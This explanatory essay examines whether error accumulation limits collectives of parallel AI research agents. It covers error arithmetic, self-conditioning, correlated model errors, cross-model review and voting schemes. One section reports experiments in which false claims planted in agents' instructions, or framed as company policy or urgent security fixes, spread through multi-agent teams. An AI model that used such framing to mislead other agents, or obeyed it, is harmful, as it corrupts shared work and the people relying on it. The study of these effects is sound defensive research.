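# Error accumulation as a limit on parallel AI researchers

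## The argument that errors limit parallel AI researchers

Error accumulation is the build-up of wrong results in a body of work whose later parts rely on earlier ones. If AI systems learn to do AI research, a company could run thousands of them in parallel, each free to build on the others' results. Some forecasters expect such a workforce to speed up AI progress a great deal. The error argument is a reason to expect a smaller speedup, because mistakes might spread so widely through the workforce, or take so much work to catch, that extra AI researchers would stop being worth running.

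The AI researchers in this argument are agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal. An agent runs some code or a search, takes in the result and picks the next step. Agents that run the same trained model are copies, and they share its knowledge and its blind spots. A collective is a set of agents that work on one goal at the same time and can use each other's output. For example, a collective might try to make a model cheaper to train. Some agents propose changes to the training method, others write the code and run trials, and all of them record their results in a shared log that any other agent can use. A single wrong entry in that log can start a buildup of errors, because other agents may base their work on it.

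### Why automation would multiply researchers

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run copies of the model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the non-profit research group Forethought, estimates that the chips that trained a frontier system of that time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Within a few years the figure would be many millions. By comparison, perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive today's biggest innovations in AI, according to Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

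One copy may do less work than one human expert. Forethought acknowledges that the first systems able to do all of a researcher's job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software became more efficient.

More AI researchers would find better algorithms, and better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better researchers. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve their successors. The phrase comes from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who used it in 1964 for what would follow the first machine smarter than a human, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly, only for capabilities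 that go to infinity in finite time, and calls the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration".

In a toy model from Forethought, the loop can speed up or slow down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three, the two researchers finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. The error argument is an objection to the model's assumption, in both cases, that two copies write twice as many useful papers as one.

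### Effective scale, λ and ceilings

Counting the copies in a collective can badly overstate what it achieves. A collective's effective scale is the number of perfectly cooperating, error-free agents that would make the same progress. If 1,000 real agents do as much research in a month as 200 ideal ones would, their effective scale is 200.

Growth economists usually use a power law to describe how the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. In the standard model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues start from, N researchers make progress at a rate proportional to N^λ, with the state of technology held fixed, where λ is called the parallelizability exponent. At λ = 1, researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, so going from 100 researchers to 10,000 makes progress a hundred times faster. At λ = 0.5, the same increase makes progress only ten times faster.

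If the pace of research follows a power law in the number of researchers, with a positive exponent λ, then enough researchers can achieve any pace, however small λ is. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, argues that real research instead has ceilings, which are rates of progress that no number of additional agents can raise. His example, in Trammell (2026), *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

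### The premises

The error argument runs as follows.

1. Agents make mistakes when they do research.
2. Some of those mistakes pass whatever checks exist, and other agents build on them.
3. As the collective grows, the damage from those mistakes, or the cost of the checking that would prevent it, grows faster than the collective's useful work.
4. Therefore, beyond some size, more agents add little or nothing.

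There is decent evidence that agents' own checks miss many of their mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The agents tried to check their finished work more than 99% of the time. When a check signalled an error, the signal was right in about 93% of cases. But many wrong solutions produced no signal, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly found.

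A lax checker can miss more on open research problems. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), reviewers read the working records behind 64 of 105 submissions from nine agents. They repeatedly found agents treating a limited check as evidence that the whole task was done, then relying on that check in later reviews while required experiments were still missing.

There is also small-scale evidence that agents reuse each other's errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in the final reports of three research systems back to the agent that introduced them. In one system, MS-Agent, the orchestrator (the agent that directs the rest) introduced 52.6% of the confirmed errors, so nearly half began with other agents and reached the final report. The share that began with other agents was about 15% in Nvidia's AI-Q and zero in TrajectoryKit. Most of the errors introduced by the orchestrators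 of MS-Agent and AI-Q concerned citations, which do less harm to later work than a false experimental result would. The study also covers reuse only within single reports, not among thousands of agents building on each other's work for months.

The remaining premise, about growth, is the most important one. Checking research certainly takes a lot of work. According to *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, people still have to inspect natural-language proofs by hand, and a subtle coding error can invalidate an experiment's conclusions. Better models may help less than one would hope. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), on automated research into data systems, warns that a stronger agent can produce more convincing work that is still subtly wrong, and that careful performance measurements take a long time whatever the model.

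But these burdens grow only in proportion to the number of results. If every result needs an hour of checking, ten times as many results need ten times as many hours, and a collective that can assign its own agents to checking spends the same share of its effort on it at any size. For the argument to work, something else has to make the burden grow faster than the output. A fixed supply of trustworthy checkers would do this. Suppose that only people can judge the results and that a laboratory's staff can judge 500 a week. Every result beyond the first 500 each week then either joins a queue or goes unchecked. Wider reuse might also make the burden grow faster, since in a larger collective a wrong result reaches more agents and more later work depends on it. But more agents also means more chances that one of them notices the error, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

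### A loss, a lower exponent or a ceiling

"Little or nothing" covers very different outcomes. The table illustrates this with the effective scale of three imaginary collectives. One loses a constant 20% of its work to errors, one has λ = 0.5, and the third has an effective scale of N/(1 + N/200), which approaches a ceiling of 200.

| Agents | Constant 20% loss | λ = 0.5 | Ceiling of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
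| 100 | 80 | 10 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 32 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 196 |

A laboratory can make up for a constant loss by running 25% more agents. With λ = 0.5, it must run four times as many agents to go twice as fast, which is expensive but possible with enough chips. If there is a ceiling, no number of agents can get past it. Errors could in principle cause a reversal, where effective scale falls as agents are added because the new agents produce wrong results faster than anyone can remove them. A laboratory that noticed this would switch some agents off, so under competent management a reversal would have the same effect as a ceiling.

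Small trials can be misleading because the collective with the ceiling stays ahead of the one with λ = 0.5 until both have about 40,000 agents. At 1,000 agents, it is well ahead.

The difference also matters for the feedback loop. In the version of the toy model where progress speeds up, a constant 20% loss stretches the first doubling to 2.5 months and the second to about 1.9, so progress still accelerates, but later. With λ = 0.5, two copies do the work of 1.4, and progress no longer accelerates, because the first doubling takes two months and the second takes 2.1.

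Mistakes that get reused are enough for a constant loss. To reach a lower λ or a ceiling, the argument needs the growth premise.

### Limits that have nothing to do with error

Losses that have other causes are easy to blame on errors. One way to separate the two kinds of losses is to imagine a collective in which every result is correct and every agent knows it. At least four things would still hold that collective back, and the losses they cause aren't due to error.

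The simplest problem is duplicated work. As Trammell points out, two teams that describe the same new algorithm produce no more value than one. Coordination also takes effort, since a million researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect coordination friction and communication overhead to grow with the size of a collective.

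Some steps also have to wait for others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues an extreme version of this, in which insight is fundamentally serial and adding agents doesn't speed it up. Faster thinking would help, because a system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could fit a year of insights into a few days. This argument doesn't depend on agents making errors.

Finally, research needs computing power for experiments, and adding copies of an AI researcher doesn't add any. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The main message was that computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck.

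In a real collective, these limits are hard to separate from error. An agent that repeats a colleague's experiment duplicates work but also checks the result. A review that must finish before the next step begins lengthens the sequence, and rerunning a suspicious trial uses some of the computing available for experiments. So if a collective's returns diminish, we can't tell from the curve alone whether errors are the cause.

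### Who argues for a limit

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes the sceptical case in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argues that an intelligence explosion needs a self-improvement loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to keep the loop from meeting these conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The more computing and agents a laboratory applies to a problem, he writes, "the more loss and repetition shows up".

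Although that sounds like the error argument, the full essay contains very little of it. "Loss" in Lambert's title means friction of every kind, and he describes three frictions. First, automated research is too narrow, because agents are good at lowering a single metric while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Second, parallel agents bring diminishing returns, because similar models draw on the same range of solutions and because people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few gain more from 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think up 300 tasks a day. (He invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about the part of a job that cannot run in parallel.) Third, companies will always have politics over who gets the chips. He never describes a wrong result passing from one agent to another, or works out what it would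 take to catch one.

Two of Lambert's points could still support an argument about errors, though he doesn't use them that way. Models that draw on the same range of solutions may well share mistakes along with ideas. He also worries about the gap between a model that is more accurate on paper and one that people find more useful. An agent that mistakes the first for the second has produced a false improvement that others may build on.

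Most other published arguments for a limit rest on diminishing returns or bottlenecks in general, with error as at best one possible cause. Cunningham and colleagues list labour, data and several kinds of computing as possible bottlenecks, but not mistakes. Trammell builds his model around the technology for dividing and recombining work, and he still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Genewein and colleagues come closest to the error argument with their "Evaluation Problem", in which self-improvement might stall or degenerate if the means of judging new systems cannot grow as fast as the systems do. They leave open how serious this is. But the problem concerns how systems are judged, and it would apply to one self-improving system as much as to a million agents.

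### What copies have going for them

The opposing argument is that AI researchers could avoid some of the problems of human organisations. New human staff need years of education and then months to learn how things are done. Trammell notes that new AI copies can start with identical weights (the numbers set during training) and identical working context, and can share code, experiment logs and machine-readable results without onboarding. He thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once, though the new number would still be finite. Genewein and colleagues add that AIs could communicate faster. An AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

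These replies are strong against worries about coordination but weaker against the error argument. A shared log makes corrections easy to spread. A collective's harness (the software that assigns tasks, passes messages and stores work) could flag a bad entry to every agent in seconds, whereas a scientific field may go on citing a retracted paper for years. But something has to find the fault first, and until then the log spreads the mistake to every agent that reads it.

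Identical starting knowledge also has drawbacks. Trammell himself calls the highly correlated biases of today's AI copies a severe limitation. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. He expects further training to eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams. For now, an agent that comes across a copy's faulty result is likely to find it plausible for the same reasons the copy did.

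## How one agent's mistake spreads through dependent work

Suppose an agent in the collective writes a script that scores models on a test of 1,000 questions, but the script mistakenly leaves blank answers out of the calculation instead of counting them as wrong. The existing training method produces a model that answers every question and gets 600 right, so it scores 60%. Another agent then tries a new method. Its model also gets 600 right but leaves 120 questions blank, so the script divides 600 by 880 and returns 68%. The new method looks like a large improvement, even though its model got no more questions right.

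The agent that tried the method records the score in the shared log. At this point the damage is one wrong entry, which anyone could remove by fixing the script and running it again. The error starts to spread when another agent accepts the entry and makes the new method the default in the training code. Other agents then spend their experiments tuning a useless method. One of them tests a rival method whose model answers everything and gets 640 right. That is a real improvement, but 64% looks worse than 68%, so the agent drops it.

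By this stage, most of the agents involved may never have seen the script. An agent that picks a learning rate for the new method relies on the false score without repeating it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how errors spread among cooperating agents, counts this as adoption too. It defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if the agent's conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. These errors are hard to trace because searching the log for the wrong number won't find all the work that rests on it.

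The mistake takes more work to repair the longer it goes uncorrected. On the first day, the repair takes one corrected line of code and two new evaluations. A month later, someone has to find every decision that used the script, repeat the comparisons, retrain the models that used the new default, and re-examine the rejected alternatives. A harness that recorded which results each experiment relied on would make the affected decisions easy to find, but the collective would still have to redo the work.

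### The arithmetic of chains

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% reliability per step, a chain of 100 steps finishes without an error about 37% of the time. If the agents catch and repair 90% of their errors before the next step begins, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the same chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

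| Dependent steps | No errors repaired | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

So repairing nine errors in ten lets a chain grow ten times longer at the same risk. Nine in ten may be too high, since even when agents on TerminalBench 2.1 correctly found an error, they repaired it only about half the time. If agents repaired half of all their errors, the 100-step chain would succeed 61% of the time.

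*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a chain can get before its chance of success drops to s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the limit is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible chain ten times longer, but it would hardly show up on a test of short tasks.

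The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that a single unrepaired error ruins the result. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose half of all chains begin with a misunderstanding that causes errors in 2% of steps, and the other half have no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of chains finish without an error instead of 37%. Some mistakes also don't ruin the result. A mislabelled chart early in a project, for example, may affect nothing later. The figures in the table are therefore a baseline, and probably a pessimistic one for work in which many errors are harmless.

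In the formula, the chance that a result is wrong depends on dependency depth, the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step relies on the one before. It doesn't depend on the number of agents. If a thousand agents each test a different training method with 99% reliability, about ten report a wrong result and the other 990 results are unaffected. A single agent that works through a hundred linked steps at the same reliability per step has a 63% chance of reaching a wrong result, even though it does only a tenth as much work.

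Separate attempts can still become dependent when someone combines them. If the collective merges all thousand methods into one training run, and any faulty part can ruin it, the run will almost certainly fail. Keeping only the highest-scoring method is also risky, because a broken evaluation can easily produce a bigger apparent gain than any real improvement. A laboratory that adds agents to test more ideas side by side can deal with both problems by checking carefully when it combines or compares the results. If it uses the extra agents to take one line of work through more steps each month, it needs good checks throughout.

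### Failure rates on longer tasks

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of a task in human working time. He used results from METR, a research organisation that tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. A curve that assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own, more complicated curve.

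An agent with a constant failure rate has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the agent needs tasks about a third as long, and for 99% they must be about a seventieth as long.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they still completed more than 20%. Perhaps people repair more of their mistakes, though Ord points out that a mixture of people with different abilities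 could produce the same pattern.

The fit was only rough. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, whereas a constant failure rate implies about three times. Ord has since changed his mind. In a February 2026 blog post, quoted in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he concludes that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the early steps of a long chain would be less likely to fail at the later ones.

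Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show any such decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It then completes 58% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would complete 34% of two-hour tasks (58% squared). It actually completes 45%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. The agent therefore seems to get more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate doesn't fall within any task.

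One way to tell the difference is to run the same task repeatedly. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 45% of the time in this example. If the pairs succeed more often than that, the failure rate is rising. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining rate in any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, all five frontier models showed signs of a rising rate.

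The evidence for a rise is fragile. It depends on repeated runs being independent, and in the newer release it disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. Even a real rise could mean either that errors compound within a task or that long tasks are harder for agents than human completion times suggest. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths. Until then, a constant rate is a reasonable default for rough estimates, but applying it to projects that last for months is guesswork.

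### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's failure rate could rise during a task because its earlier mistakes cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each five-letter word in it. Each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. When they answered without reasoning first, most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

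The researchers then rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but they made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose.

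Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Making models larger didn't solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the model's context helped, but telling the model to verify its answers did not fully work.

Newer models may be largely free of self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right, and today's frontier models also reason this way. But Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 and its rivals only on how many additions they could do in a single turn (2,176 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet), and there seems to be no published test of self-conditioning in models from 2026. The effect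 also appeared in more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping, so it is too early to assume that it has gone.

Self-conditioning makes an agent that has already made an error less likely to get the rest of its work right, so there is more to repair. It doesn't change the chance that a chain stays free of errors, because it begins only after the first error.

Preventing self-conditioning doesn't remove inherited errors. A model that adds every new number correctly to a wrong total still ends up with a wrong total. Similarly, an agent can tune the useless training method without making any mistakes of its own. Handing the work to a fresh agent with an empty history would prevent self-conditioning, but if the new agent reads the log, it still starts from the false 68%.

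### What happens when agents read each other's errors

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors spread easily between agents. They built teams of three or four agents in six popular multi-agent frameworks, but didn't name the model that ran the agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source moving in the first agent's instructions, and counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did so in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Some teams had a reviewer, but that didn't reliably stop the error.

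How far an error spread depended on where it entered. In two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a supervisor hands out work and collects the results. An error that began with the supervisor reached the whole team, but when it began with a worker, the infection rate was only 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. In a research collective, a shared evaluation script is in much the same position as a supervisor, since everyone uses its output.

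However, whether agents accepted a false claim depended on how it was presented. In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. When stated plainly, the claims rarely made it into the finished work, although they did in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task. When the same claims were presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, they got through in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32% to 52%. The outdated notice in the main experiment had similar authority because it was in an agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to follow. A false result in a research log has less formal authority than company policy, but it comes with a supporting number and script. Neither experiment tested how agents treat that kind of claim.

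The spread can be modeled much like an epidemic. In each round, an agent that reads an affected colleague's output takes on the error with probability β, and an affected agent drops it with probability δ. If each of n agents reads all the others, the number of affected agents initially grows when β(n − 1) is greater than δ. For the attacks in AutoGen, where the agents share one conversation, the best fit had a β of 0.36 and a δ of only 0.002, meaning that agents picked up errors readily and almost never dropped them.

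With δ held fixed as the group grows, the formula implies that errors spread more easily in a larger group if everyone reads everything. But a larger group also has more chances to notice an error, which the formula ignores. The experiments can't show which effect is larger, since no team had more than five members.

Xie and colleagues also varied how late a correction arrived. When it came at step 2, the team had already produced an average of one round of contaminated work, and when it came at step 6, the average was 3.9 rounds. This measure counts work done before the correction, so it rises with delay almost automatically. It shows how much work there is to redo but doesn't test whether agents stick to an error after someone points it out.

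To contain the errors, the researchers added a layer of software that split each message into single claims, blocked those it found to be false and sent them back for rewriting. This kept the final result clean in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how much the layer checked. The strictest setting used 2.7 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per clean, usable result as the lightest. Blocking was essential, because when the layer looked for false claims but let them through, only 3% of runs ended clean, against 2% with no defence at all. The layer could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, which nobody has for an open research question.

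*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models make naturally and found that errors shrank along the chain. The experiment had 500 runs, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. A score for unsupported claims, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 to 0.27 over three agents and from 0.41 to 0.35 over two.

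The researchers also traced individual claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, made 19% less wrong, left errors in 21%, and made errors worse in 7%. Another 11% disappeared, so some of the improvement came from saying less. In about 4% of cases, an agent spoiled or removed a true claim. Over three agents, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, even though the answers contained fewer unsupported claims.

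The choice of models exaggerates the fall in unsupported claims. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA always went third, and LLaMA may make fewer such claims regardless of position. A separate test varied the order, which allows a fairer comparison. In that test, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first. Reading earlier answers does seem to help, but only a little over half as much as the headline figures suggest.

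The type of claim probably explains the opposite results better than the fact that one team planted its errors and the other didn't. A model can often spot a false statement about photosynthesis from memory, but no agent could tell from memory whether the team's data source had moved. An agent can't check the 68% in the log from memory either, because the training method is new. It could find the fault by opening the script or by scoring the model in some other way. Asking ten copies to vote on whether the entry looks right would add very little if none of them did either of these things.

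## Why copies of one model miss each other's mistakes

A collective of unreliable agents can give the same step to several of them and take the majority answer. Suppose each agent gets a step wrong 10% of the time and the agents err independently. The majority answer can be wrong only if most of the agents err, which happens 2.8% of the time with three agents, 0.9% with five and 0.03% with eleven. A single agent would almost never finish a chain of 100 such steps without an error, but eleven agents voting on every step would succeed about 97% of the time.

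Majority voting works only if the agents make different mistakes. If eleven copies all fail on the same 10% of steps, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time and uses eleven times as much compute. Real copies share some mistakes but not all, because some are random slips and others come from the weights they have in common.

### What a correlated agent adds

The usual measure of this overlap is the pairwise correlation ρ, which is 0 if two agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose n agents each estimate some quantity and the collective averages their estimates. If a single estimate has error variance σ², the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n if the agents were independent. So averaging n correlated agents is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

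| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is ρ = 0.2, a thousand agents working on the same question are equivalent to about five independent agents, and adding more can't raise that number above five. This limits how reliable a single answer can be, but it doesn't limit the pace of research, because the agents can work on different questions.

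The formula concerns the variance of an average, so it is only a guide to majority votes, which depend on whether more than half of the agents err. Suppose agents err on 10% of steps overall, and only on hard steps. If 22% of steps are hard and each agent has a 45% chance of failing at them, a large enough vote gets every step right. If 18% are hard and the chance of failure is 55%, a large vote gets every hard step wrong and does worse than a single agent. The correlation is 0.39 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so by the formula a very large group is equivalent to 2.6 independent agents in the first and 2 in the second. These values are close even though voting eliminates errors in the first case and adds them in the second.

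### How often models share mistakes

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate by giving 15 models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They collected about 350 answers per question from each model. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies worth 1.1 independent agents. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, so thirty would be worth about 1.7.

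Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. The random part of the errors averaged out as expected, but most of the error was a misjudgment of the question that every copy shared. The models were fairly small, had their reasoning modes turned off, and couldn't look anything up, so a correlation of 0.9 is probably too high for a frontier agent with tools.

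Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller one, Stanford's Helm, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the larger one, where questions had up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

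Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, coming from the same company added about two percentage points to the rate of agreement, while one standard deviation more accuracy in either model added over five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. It compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that such accuracies would produce by chance. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend, since two good models that correctly answer a mislabelled question are both marked wrong for the same answer.

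More recent models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.1% of the problems. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models fail together, so a laboratory would have to measure that rate directly.

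Multiple-choice tests may hide shared failures, and research questions rarely come with a list of options that includes the right answer. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one of Chen's models chose the right option. When the models answered the same questions without options, all of them failed on ten. A panel of language models graded these answers, so some of the ten could be grading errors.

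### When one copy reviews another

A copy that reviews the script with the blank-answer mistake may find the faulty line as reasonable as its author did. It also sees only work that got past the author's own checks, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones this model tends to miss.

If two reviewers each notice 60% of faults, together they find 84% when their misses are independent, but only 60% when they always miss the same faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 faults planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the faults, while one review by a copy and one by a different model found 56.7%.

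However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different. The records of Claude's reviews also contain no raw model output, which makes them hard to verify.

Using a different model as the reviewer can even make results worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewers could rewrite the code but not run it.

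| Writer | Solved without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own work, it fixed three solutions and broke three. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own and broke six, so a copy can be a useful reviewer if many of the mistakes are slips that a second look would catch. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three solutions and broke 13. On these problems, the reviewer's ability to solve them mattered more than whether it tended to make different mistakes.

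Models also seem biased towards work that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports the same preference for familiar reasoning, and finds that models gained little from checking their own solutions.

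### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies has nevertheless worked on a very long chain of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used copies of one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and each move depends on the position the last one left.

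MAKER has each agent choose a single move. The agent receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking fresh agents until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each agent is right with probability p, and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

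Suppose each agent is right 99.9% of the time, about as often as the small model was. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

This took at least three calls to the model per move, so more than three million in total. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For agents that are right 99% of the time, a lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of completing a thousand steps, and a lead of four gives at least the same chance for a million. The votes on each move can also run in parallel. So on this task, dealing with errors takes up a fairly constant share of the collective's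 work, and errors don't impose a ceiling.

The steps have to be tiny, though. If each agent made several moves at once, two agents' answers would match only if every move matched, and the compute needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The agents' errors also had to be nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since such answers often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

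The puzzle suits voting because each step has one correct answer under the given strategy, and an agent that follows the strategy will usually find it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from coming up with one, which they call insight, and they tested only execution. In research, the most common answer may be wrong. If only 40% of agents recognize that a result is misleading and the rest all accept it, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, which is worse than asking one agent.

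Research proposals are also hard to put to a vote, because two agents that design good experiments will rarely design the same one. Voting on small steps first requires a way to divide the problem into them. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from agents that vote on how to break up large multiplications, but they leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

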